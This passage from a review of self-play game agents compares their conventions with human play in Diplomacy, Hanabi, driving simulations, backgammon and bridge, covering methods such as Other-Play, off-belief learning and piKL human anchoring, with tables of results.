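| Two players | DORA | Top human players | 78% | 50% |
| Seven players | DORA | Six SearchBots | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Seven players | SearchBot | Six DORAs | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| Seven players | DORA, first run | Six DORAs from the second run | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| Seven players | DORA, second run | Six DORAs from the first run | 3.2% | 14.3% |

Neither a lone SearchBot among six DORAs nor a lone DORA among six SearchBots did well, so neither agent is simply stronger than the other. How well each does depends on the other players. Strength still matters, because a lone DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games.

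The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did worse among copies of the other than DORA did among SearchBots. We would expect this from the east-or-west example. But two runs cannot show how many equilibria there are, and outsiders of any kind may also do worse among DORAs than among SearchBots.

Bakhtin and colleagues also started self-play from networks trained on human games. The resulting agent scored only 3.2% among six DORAs. Among six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 updates but 28.4% after 300,000. The networks had started with human conventions, and self-play did not train them to keep those conventions.

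All the seven-player evidence in the table comes from games between programs, with SearchBot standing in for people. DORA's later games in a tournament with human players are a more direct test. The scores also do not show what DORA does differently. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that allies may disagree about which unit attacks and which supports, or about which region to attack, but they do not list the conventions DORA learned. Such conventions are easier to see in Hanabi.

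### Hanabi, where hints mean more than they say

In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. A team starts with eight hints and can regain used ones, mainly by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game.

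Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card fully. People, even beginners in their first game, make up for this by asking why a teammate gave a particular hint. If someone points out a single red card early on, its owner can guess that it is a red 1, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack is ready for its 2, but nobody has played the red 1. Anna tells Carl that he has a 2. Carl will assume that it is the white 2 and play it, but Ben can see that it is red. Ben concludes that he must have the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card, and that Anna has seen it. He plays it before Carl's turn, and Carl then plays the red 2, so one hint gets two cards played. Players can work this out without agreeing on it beforehand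 if they trust one another to give useful hints.

Self-trained agents also give hints extra meanings, but the meanings may have nothing to do with the cards. Bard and colleagues describe one agent that used colour hints to signal that a teammate's fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another agent used each colour to indicate a different card to play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found an agent that hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

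*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show why self-play favors such codes. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess scores 10 and a wrong one −10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to let Bob see the animal. In self-play, a code such as "on means cat" always scores 10, so showing Bob the animal would only lower the score. But the opposite code works just as well, and two agents with opposite codes always score −10. Strangers who picked their codes at random would average zero, while showing Bob the animal would score 7 every time.

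### What happens with a new partner

Researchers measure how much an agent relies on its own conventions by pairing agents from different training runs. If J(i, j) is the average score when an agent from run i plays with one from run j, then for S runs

$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(i,i), \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j)$$

In the game with one choice between east and west, agents average 1 in self-play and about 1/2 in cross-play. Bard and colleagues found a much larger gap in two-player Hanabi. Ten agents from separate runs each scored at least 20 points with copies of themselves, but some scored almost nothing with any of the others.

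Hu and colleagues got a similar result with 12 newer agents. They also tested two agents with people, one trained with ordinary self-play and the other with Other-Play. Other-Play shuffles the colours differently for each partner during training, so the pair cannot rely on a code that gives each colour its own meaning.

| Agent in two-player Hanabi | With itself | With agents from other runs | With people |
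|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 12 agents | 23.97 | 2.52 | not tested |
| Self-play, the agent that people played with | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 |
| Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 15.75 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, because the 12 agents had four different network designs, while the agents in the second row differed only in their random starts. The people were 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and each played one game with each agent. Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after a third wrong play, although the published rules give them zero. Teams made a third wrong play in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with Other-Play, so both averages would be lower under the published rules.

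Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether agents from different research groups might be even less compatible than those from different runs of the same code. They used Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game, and varied the technical details to create 11 versions of the program. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the details made no meaningful difference. They have not repeated the test with ordinary self-play or in Hanabi.

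Separate runs do not always learn different conventions. Bard and colleagues trained a second kind of agent, called Rainbow, whose runs all learned nearly the same strategy. Rainbow mostly hinted at ranks, usually to say that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the runs agreed partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left it few strategies to choose from. Rainbow still did badly when paired with agents of the first kind.

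Forkel and colleagues found that the gap can depend on one training setting, the reward an agent gets for keeping its choices random. With a low reward, agents in four-player Hanabi averaged 24.59 points with copies of themselves (self-play) and 0.31 with agents from other runs (cross-play). With a reward five times as large, they averaged 24.34 and 24.10. In the two-player game, cross-play rose from 15.45 to 24.45 while self-play fell by only 0.03, so the agents' arbitrary codes had added almost nothing to their scores.

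The larger reward probably works by preventing an agent from committing to east just because of a few lucky games. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of training, a large enough reward brings every run to the same policy, though that policy may be a poor one. In Yokai, the gap closed only when the reward was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well. The experiments paired programs only with other programs, so they do not show whether people could have played with these agents.

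### How people rated their partners

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The participants did not know which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better. One player complained about Other-Play: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

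The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players have more conventions of their own for a partner to break. Three participants scored 24 points with Other-Play, one short of perfect, but all three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Other-Play was designed for unfamiliar partners, so an ordinary self-play agent might well have received lower ratings.

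A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found a smaller difference. In it, 241 people each played with two of eight agents, and their ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play were about equal. The earlier panel's experience may explain some of the difference between the studies. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that starts from the literal meaning of hints about the cards, were among the highest rated. These agents had not studied human games either, so people do not dislike every partner that learned from scratch.

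Participants could also press a button when their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the hints had already shown that the card was unplayable. Such moves were rare when two agents played together. Agents may make them more often with people because they interpret human hints using their own conventions. To the person, the move looks like a blunder rather than the result of an unfamiliar convention.

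### Strange conventions or equal choices

Many of these conventions are equally good under the rules. Swapping the meanings of red and blue hints throughout a strategy leaves its score unchanged, as does swapping east and west for the two allies. Human conventions can be just as arbitrary, and someone who learned Hanabi with one group may have to relearn parts of it with another. DORA's two runs suggest that conventions in Diplomacy can also differ between groups, since neither run's agent could play well among copies of the other.

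But some conventions are easier than others for people to work out. Hu and colleagues point out that people coordinate with strangers by using shared associations. For example, two friends who have lost each other would both think to look at a famous landmark. In Hanabi, people also assume that a hint is about the cards it points to, so a newcomer can work out that a hinted card is probably playable, but not that a certain colour means "discard your first card". In self-play, an agent's partner is a copy that uses the same conventions, so neither has to work them out.

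The self-play agent that people played with averaged 20.99 points with agents from other training runs and 9.15 with people. If its conventions were purely arbitrary, it should have done about as badly with both, so the gap is some evidence that the runs had something in common that people did not share. Human error explains part of the difference, since *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* reports that pairs of people average only 17 on an online platform.

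People can invent strange conventions too. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, ignores the literal meaning of hints and uses them as a code. Each teammate has four cards and could play or discard any of them, which makes eight possible recommendations, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the best recommendations for the four teammates are 3, 5, 0 and 6. They add up to 14, and dividing by 8 leaves a remainder of 6, so HatBot gives the hint that stands for 6. The teammate whose number is 5 can see the other three hands and work out their numbers, 3, 0 and 6, which add up to 9. Only adding 5 gives a total with a remainder of 6. The other three teammates find their own numbers in the same way, so HatBot can advise all four with one hint.

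In Bard and colleagues' five-player tests, a program with a related code averaged 24.89 points, while their self-trained agents averaged 15.26 and 16.80. Few people would use such a code in a game, but people could understand why it works. A convention can therefore be unlike human play because it carries more information than people can comfortably handle, whether a mathematician designed it or an agent learned it in training.

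The codes that self-play invents are also fairly easy to decipher. Bard and colleagues found several by counting how often each action followed each hint. Once someone explains that a hint of a certain colour means "discard your first card", a partner can use the rule immediately. Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards, but the experiments did not let them do this with the agents. Scores in Siu and colleagues' study rose in the second set of three games, but people had changed partners by then, so they may have been getting better at the game rather than at reading a particular agent.

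## Modelling human players during training

DORA and Ataraxos both predict other players' choices as if those players were copies of the agent itself. This does little harm in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a game with allies it can ruin any plan that depends on an ally's help. An agent that has to work with people needs to predict what they will do, and the most direct way to learn this is from human examples.

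### How few examples can settle a convention

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) trained ten simulated cars to reach goals on a grid without colliding. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. A car trained under one convention did badly among nine cars trained under the other.

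They then repeated the training with a few recorded choices from the group the car would later join. Training still used the usual reward, but now also favoured policies that made those choices likely. Twenty recorded choices, two from each car, were enough for self-play to settle on the group's side of the road, though far too few to learn to drive by imitation.

In another of their games, two players could each collect plants worth 1 point or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because a player who hunts alone earns nothing. When training also included a moderate number of examples from hunters, the agents often learned to hunt it. The groups in these experiments were other programs that followed a consistent convention. People are less consistent, and they make mistakes that an agent should not copy.

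### Reward minus distance from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that uses human games without copying them outright. It starts with a network trained to imitate people, which serves as a human anchor, a fixed policy that the agent pays a penalty for leaving. Write Q(a) for the expected reward of action a, τ(a) for the anchor's probability of choosing it and π(a) for the agent's. The agent maximises

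$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the agent from the anchor, and λ sets its price. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\tau(a')\,e^{Q(a')/\lambda}}$$

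In Diplomacy, the program recalculates its policy over many rounds as the other players' policies also change. A second setting also smooths the policy in early rounds, but its effect fades to zero in the limit, leaving only the effect of λ.

Suppose an alien action is worth 1.0 and people choose it 1% of the time, while a human action is worth 0.8 and people choose it 99% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds of the alien action, which start at 1 to 99, by e^(0.2/λ).

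| λ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the alien action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 6.9% |
| 0.0435 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 485 million | over 99.999% |

A tenfold change in λ takes the agent from nearly always playing the human action to nearly always playing the alien one. The difference in value between the two actions matters just as much. If the human action were worth 0 instead of 0.8, the agent would choose the alien one more than 99% of the time even at λ = 0.1. An agent trained this way therefore keeps to human habits unless they would lead to a much worse result.

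The anchor also affects the action values. In Diplomacy, piKL gives every player an anchor, so Q(a) is the value of an action when the others play roughly as people do. An attack that succeeds only if an ally understands a private code would therefore get a low value, whereas DORA would give it a high value because it evaluates actions as if its allies knew the code.

Search can make an agent stronger while keeping its play close to that of humans. In chess, Jacob and colleagues added AlphaZero-style search to Maia, a network trained on human games. With 50 simulated continuations per move, its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. When they let the search depart further from Maia's probabilities, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In both chess and Go, some search settings won more than 90% of games against the network alone and also predicted human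 moves better than it did. The gain in accuracy in chess was larger for stronger players, probably because they look further ahead and a network that only imitates their moves misses some of that calculation.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. DORA's first choice for a unit matched the human order only 29.1% of the time.

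### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus much like DORA, but replaced the calculation on each turn with a version of piKL. Since some people play closer to habit than others, the program draws a new λ for each player in every round of the calculation. During a real game, these values range from 0.0001 to 0.1, but the agent chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It therefore models the other players as more human-like than itself. On the first turn, it uses λ = 0.01 instead, to make its openings more varied and human-like.

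The team tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. They also entered DORA and an agent trained to find the best response to a model that imitates people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour, so the participants had no financial reason to collude. Seven equally strong players would each have an average score of 14.3%.

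| Agent | Average score with people | Standard error | Rank by rating, of 43 | Score among other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 | 29% |
| Best response to imitated people | 23% | 4 | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 | 13% |

The smaller of the two λ values used in training was 0.01 for "High" and 0.0001 for "Low". Both versions had higher average scores than every person who played at least three games. With 50 games per agent, the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than the best-response agent. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. DORA did about as well as a typical participant, a poor result for a program whose method had beaten top players in the two-player version.

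Three experts each reviewed seven games by every agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours at once, and in one game it attacked its only ally. One expert noticed that DORA repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack when it played Turkey, and that it did not allow for human vindictiveness. An agent that models everyone as a copy of itself could easily make these mistakes.

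The best-response agent signalled cooperation to nearly everybody, which one expert considered no better than signalling to nobody. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", though they had reviewed different games. A third said it made some plays "you would not expect from a human player" that were stronger than a person's. An anchored agent can thus seem humanlike overall and still make some moves a person would not.

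Anchoring an agent to human play throughout training does more than starting it from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started with networks taught on human games but had no anchor during self-play. As self-play continued, it got worse at predicting what people did in about 630 games held back from training, while the anchored Diplodocus-High stayed accurate as its score rose. Playing against other programs, the agent without the anchor had an average score of 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%. AlphaStar kept its anchor, a penalty for departing from human play, throughout training.

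In 2022, Meta's Cicero extended this approach to full Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing before each turn. A planner related to piKL predicted the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and chose Cicero's own. A language model trained on human conversations then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents. Cicero needed human data because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

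### Learning from an imitation of people

An agent trained against an imitator of human players can learn to exploit quirks that real people lack, a weakness that piKL partly addresses. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained an imitator on about 235,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online platform. The imitator averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself. An agent trained as the best response to the imitator averaged 23.19 points with it, but only 16.73 when tested with 56 people. Beginners and lost games, which counted as zero, account for some of the drop, but Hu and colleagues also suspect that the agent had adapted to flaws in the imitator.

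The alternative, piKL3, uses an anchor in three places. It first improves the imitator with piKL search, so that the imitator covers stronger players. It then trains a partner for the improved imitator, with a penalty for actions that people rarely take. Finally, the agent searches before each move to catch serious mistakes in situations it didn't encounter in training.

piKL3 averaged 17.18 points with the same 56 people, about the same as the simpler agent. Human experts averaged 14.54 with them, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three partners with confidence. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents, averaging 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

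The 14 participants who described themselves as experts scored 23.14 with a human expert but 19.29 with piKL3. Experts share conventions that they discuss on forums, and many play on sites other than the one that supplied the training games. An anchor therefore makes an agent play more like the people in its data, whose habits may differ from those of the people it plays with.

Human games are often scarce, so in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) first trained a network by self-play in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and then fitted it to human games. They reasoned that people play closer to optimally than to randomly, so the network needs human data only to learn how people fall short. When tested with simulated human partners, agents trained with ordinary imitators of human play did worse than plain self-play agents, while agents trained with the human models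 built from self-play did best.

### A few hours of human driving

Driving has conventions too, and a small amount of human data can help a lot there. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave simulated cars +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They trained one policy on that reward alone and others with an added penalty for departing from an anchor, a model trained to imitate recorded human driving. Each anchor was trained on a different amount of that data. Every policy also had about 63 years of simulated experience.

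The team tested each policy in 10,000 new nine-second scenes, in which the other road users followed recorded human paths. The table gives the share of scenes in which the tested car caused a collision. The last column is for a program that learned mainly by imitation.

| Human driving used | Self-play, with an anchor if there were data | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
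| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | not tested | 1.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first 30 minutes of data. The remaining collisions were also less severe. With an anchor, 2.0% of collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without one. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, 30 minutes of data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. The imitator scored higher, at 0.755, but crashed more often, so closer resemblance to people did not guarantee safer driving.

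Much of the change was in speed. The policy without an anchor finished its trips in 38 steps on average and the anchored one in 64, because the reward is higher for arriving early and people are in less of a hurry. Slower driving might prevent many collisions by itself, so the lower collision rate is not evidence that the cars learned subtler conventions, such as who should yield. The anchored cars also left the road slightly more often, in 1.1–1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%.

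No people took part in these tests. Recorded drivers follow their original paths and cannot react to the tested car. The team also tested the policies among cars that react by fixed rules. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time. The 30-minute figure excludes the road maps, starting positions and destinations, which came from real traffic for every policy.

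### Doing without human data

Other-play and off-belief learning try to avoid private conventions without any human examples. Other-play, which trained one of the Hanabi agents that people played with, relies on symmetries, ways of relabelling a game that leave its rules unchanged. In each training game, it applies a random relabelling φ to the partner's policy and maximises the average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

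Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy, but agents from separate runs usually choose different levers. Relabelling shuffles the nine, so a player who picks one of them matches a partner who does the same only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The tenth lever always keeps its label, so an agent trained by other-play chooses it and scores 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

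Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on a symmetry its designers have listed. In Hanabi, they listed the symmetry between colours, but one agent still learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removed the hidden meanings more directly. Its agent chooses each action on the assumption that all past actions were random and all future ones will be sensible. If a partner points out a green card, the agent learns only that the card is green, since a random player could have given that hint for no reason. To enforce this, training replaces the agent's unseen cards with others that fit the literal hints, then continues the game. A secret code then fails because the new cards may not be the ones the partner was describing.

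This produces a first-level policy without conventions. A second-level agent assumes that past actions came from the first-level policy, so it can infer that a partner probably gave a hint because the hint was useful. Each further level adds another step of this reasoning. People also reason this way, but usually for only a few steps.

| Training in two-player Hanabi | With a copy | With other runs | With an imitator of people |
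|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had different network designs, so their row is only roughly comparable. The other rows show that agreement between training runs does not guarantee agreement with people. The first level of off-belief learning scored slightly lower than other-play when paired with agents from other runs, but 5 points higher when paired with the imitator. Across runs, other-play agents had consistently learned to signal playable cards by rank, while people use both rank and colour.

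Agents trained with human games score about 23 points with a model that imitates human players, but they practised with similar imitators, so the comparison favours them. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* also calls the comparison unfair because the other methods use no human data. Tests with people would be better evidence, but they are expensive, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use imitators instead. There is reason to treat scores with imitators cautiously, since the best-response agent scored 23.19 with its imitator but 16.73 with people.

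Some conventions also cannot be worked out from the rules. When two allies choose between east and west at the same moment, off-belief learning works exactly like self-play and can end up with either direction. Other-play can do no better than choosing at random, because swapping east and west doesn't change the game. The rules also don't determine whether to drive on the left or the right, but Lerer and Peysakhovich's cars could learn which side to use from 20 observations.

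## Which features predict humanlike strategies

The six games differ in many ways at once. The table compares them using one agent per game.

| | Chess | Go | Poker | Stratego | StarCraft II | No-press Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero | Pluribus | Ataraxos | AlphaStar | DORA |
| Players | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Hidden information | None | None | Cards | Piece types | Units out of view | Orders for the turn |
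| Need for allies | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Size of the exploration problem | About 35 moves per position | About 250 moves per position | Almost any bet size | Over 10^33 starting arrangements | About 10^26 actions per step | Often over 10^20 sets of orders per turn |
| Human games in training | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement with human choices | 40–48% (Leela) | 49–51% | – | – | – | 29% |
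| How its play looked | Familiar openings, unusual sacrifices | Familiar corner play, new variations | Familiar bluffing, unusual bets | Familiar bluffing, unusual arrangements | Familiar control, unusual strategies | Attacked too many neighbours |
| Human concepts in its network | Many | – | – | – | – | – |
| Results with partners | Poor with weaker programs | No partners | No partners | No partners | No partners | Average among people |

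A dash means no known result. The games cannot be ranked by agreement rate, because the rates are for online players' moves in chess, professionals' moves in Go and orders for single units in Diplomacy.

The evidence for alien play in poker, Stratego and StarCraft consists of impressions. Many descriptions of alien play, in these games and in Go, come from journalists or from players who had lost to the program, such as Ke Jie and Dong Kim. They may remember the few strange moves better than the many ordinary ones. Observers also disagree. *Learning to Play* reports that commentators found AlphaGo's style refreshing and some of its surprising moves beautiful, while Michael Redmond sensed something inhuman in its games against itself.

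Researchers chose these games because people play them, so the sample leaves out games that people would find dull or impossible. The six games also cover at most six of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no features. Comparing pairs of agents that differ in only one or two ways is more informative.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy but was only average among people in the seven-player game. Both versions have the same map, units, orders and victory condition, and both hide the same information. DORA used no human games in either. Hidden information and human-made rules therefore cannot explain the difference.

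The seven-player game adds both more players and a need for allies, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Training also differed because seven-player games take four to five times as long. Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network for them and left out the search for new orders during an early stage of training. The seven-player agent may simply have learned its game less well.

The two-player and seven-player results also measure only how well DORA performs. Nobody has reported how often the two-player version chooses the same orders as people. It may play just as strangely as the seven-player version without getting worse results.

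### Diplomacy with and without a human start

The best agent that started from human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, compared with DORA's 11.0%. But unlike DORA, it also used a fixed network trained on human games to propose orders throughout training, never searched for new orders, and stopped after 50,000 updates instead of 600,000. Bakhtin and colleagues trained other versions that allow a closer comparison.

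| Start | Proposals during training | Search for new orders | Updates | Score among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Learned | No | 300,000 | 3.5% |
| Random | Learned | In the last 60,000 updates | 360,000 | 8.0% |
| Human games | Learned | No | 300,000 | 18.6% |
| Human games | Fixed, from human games | No | 300,000 | 28.4% |

With 300,000 updates, learned proposals and no search for new orders, starting training from human data raised the score from 3.5% to 18.6%. Keeping the human proposals fixed raised it by another 10 percentage points.

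Human games, though, supply both conventions that SearchBot shares and good orders that an agent with a random start may never find. A short period of searching for new orders more than doubled the score of the agent trained from scratch, so some of its weakness came from poor exploration. But skill cannot be the whole explanation, because the best agent with a human start scored only 3.2% against six DORAs.

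### Six-player poker and Diplomacy

Like DORA, Pluribus used regret minimization and trained without human games. Its wins over professionals suggest that the need for allies matters more than the number of players.

The comparison between Pluribus and DORA is the loosest of the three. Poker has far fewer actions to explore than Diplomacy, and its hands are short. Pluribus faced professionals, while DORA faced a mixture of beginners and experts. The two programs also search differently.

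### Weighing the five features

Hidden information explains why agents bluff and vary their choices, but it does not predict how humanlike they are overall. Agents mix familiar ideas with unusual details both in chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, and in poker and Stratego, where some information is hidden.

People designed all six games, so the table cannot show how much human-designed rules contribute to humanlike play. Such rules are not enough on their own, since DORA played a popular board game and still did not fit in with people. The chess variants and hide-and-seek are better evidence that rules shape strategy, though not that rules make strategy humanlike.

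Opponent modelling predicts how well an agent does with people better than it predicts whether the agent plays like them. In the Diplomacy tournament, the agent trained to find the best response to imitated people scored 23%, compared with 13% for DORA. But one of the experts who reviewed the games for Bakhtin and colleagues called both agents "very non-human albeit in very different ways". An agent can predict people well and still respond in ways no person would. In poker and Stratego, programs have beaten people without modelling how people play.

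The need to cooperate mainly affects how much unfamiliar play hurts a team's results. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much people gain from conventions in Hanabi. It calculates how often a played card would fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then subtracts how often it actually fails. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people and 16.4 for people playing with AI partners. It also varied among AI partners. With three different agents, the literal hints implied failure rates of 38–41%, but people's actual failure rates ranged from 14.4% to 34.4%.

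*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* applies the same measure to agents trained by off-belief learning. People gained more from conventions than agents at any of the five levels, but their advantage came mostly from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, as in the finesse. On the conventions that both groups used, people did no better than level-2 agents. The difference between people and self-trained agents can therefore be concentrated in one kind of move, even in a cooperative game.

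Human data has the most direct effect on how closely an agent's play resembles people's, as expected when training penalises the agent for departing from human play. Starting from human play has less effect on its own. In games among Diplomacy programs, Bakhtin and colleagues found that also keeping the human proposals fixed raised the average score from 15% to 20%, still well below the scores of the anchored Diplodocus agents.

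These results suggest that in most games people play, an agent trained without human games should combine familiar general ideas with unfamiliar details. Those details should hurt it only when it has to cooperate with partners who do not share them. Backgammon, bridge and a team shooting game can test this prediction because it was not based on them.

### Backgammon openings that experts adopted

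In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start. Both players can see the whole board, and neither has a partner.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned to forecast the result of a backgammon game by playing against itself. The program chose the move with the best forecast, and training moved each forecast towards the next one and the last forecast towards the actual result. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit opposing checkers, avoid leaving its own alone, and build safe points with two or more checkers, all of which human players value.

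TD-Gammon's openings were less familiar. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which meant placing a single checker on a valuable point. They accepted a high risk of a hit because they could build a strong position if the opponent missed. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, which meant moving one of its two rearmost checkers forward a single point. After the former world champion Bill Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and won notable tournament games with it. By 1995, slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

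The program was not yet stronger than the best people. Successive versions lost 13 points in 51 games, 7 points in 38 games and 1 point in 40 games against top players. Experts could still adopt its opening move, the split, because it was as easy to play as the old one. Whether the split counts as humanlike depends on when the human games used for comparison were played, as with the 3-3 invasion in Go.

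Backgammon fits the prediction, with two reservations. The strong versions of TD-Gammon had hand-written inputs for expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade, and without them the best network reached only a strong intermediate level. The evidence for the split also came partly from TD-Gammon playing out each position thousands of times, so that evidence was not independent of the program's own preference. Tournament results provide some independent support.

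Tesauro proposes another feature, whether the game involves chance. Dice push a program into varied positions, but without them it may explore only a narrow range and settle on a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself. KataGo's failure to defend its large rings looks like an example. How widely a game makes its players explore may therefore predict blind spots better than any of the five features.

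### Bridge bidding

Bridge is a card game between two pairs of partners, and no player can see another's hand. Before the cards are played, the players take turns bidding. Each bid names a number of tricks (rounds of four cards) and usually a trump suit, and must be higher than the previous bid. The final bid sets the target, but earlier bids also give a partner information about the bidder's cards. Some human partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on what their bids mean.

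Team games do not always have this problem. Unlike bridge partners, who cannot share their information, the five heroes of OpenAI Five share all of theirs. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this makes Dota 2 equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game.

In *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020) trained a bridge-bidding agent by self-play, without human games. Their method sometimes tests changes to both partners' bids together, because a player who changes convention alone only confuses their partner. The agent beat WBridge5, a champion program that follows human conventions, by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. IMPs are the usual scoring units in team bridge, and about 1.5 per deal separates a top professional team from an advanced amateur one.

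Tian and colleagues compared the bridge agent's opening bids with Standard American, a common human bidding system. Players estimate a hand's strength by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack.

| Opening bid | Self-trained agent | Standard American |
|---|---|---|
| One heart | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts | 12 or more points, at least 5 hearts |
| One no-trump | 12–17 points, balanced suits | 15–17 points, balanced suits |
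| Two clubs | 6–13 points, at least 5 clubs | 22 or more points |
| Two hearts | 8–15 points, at least 5 hearts | 5–11 points, at least 6 hearts |

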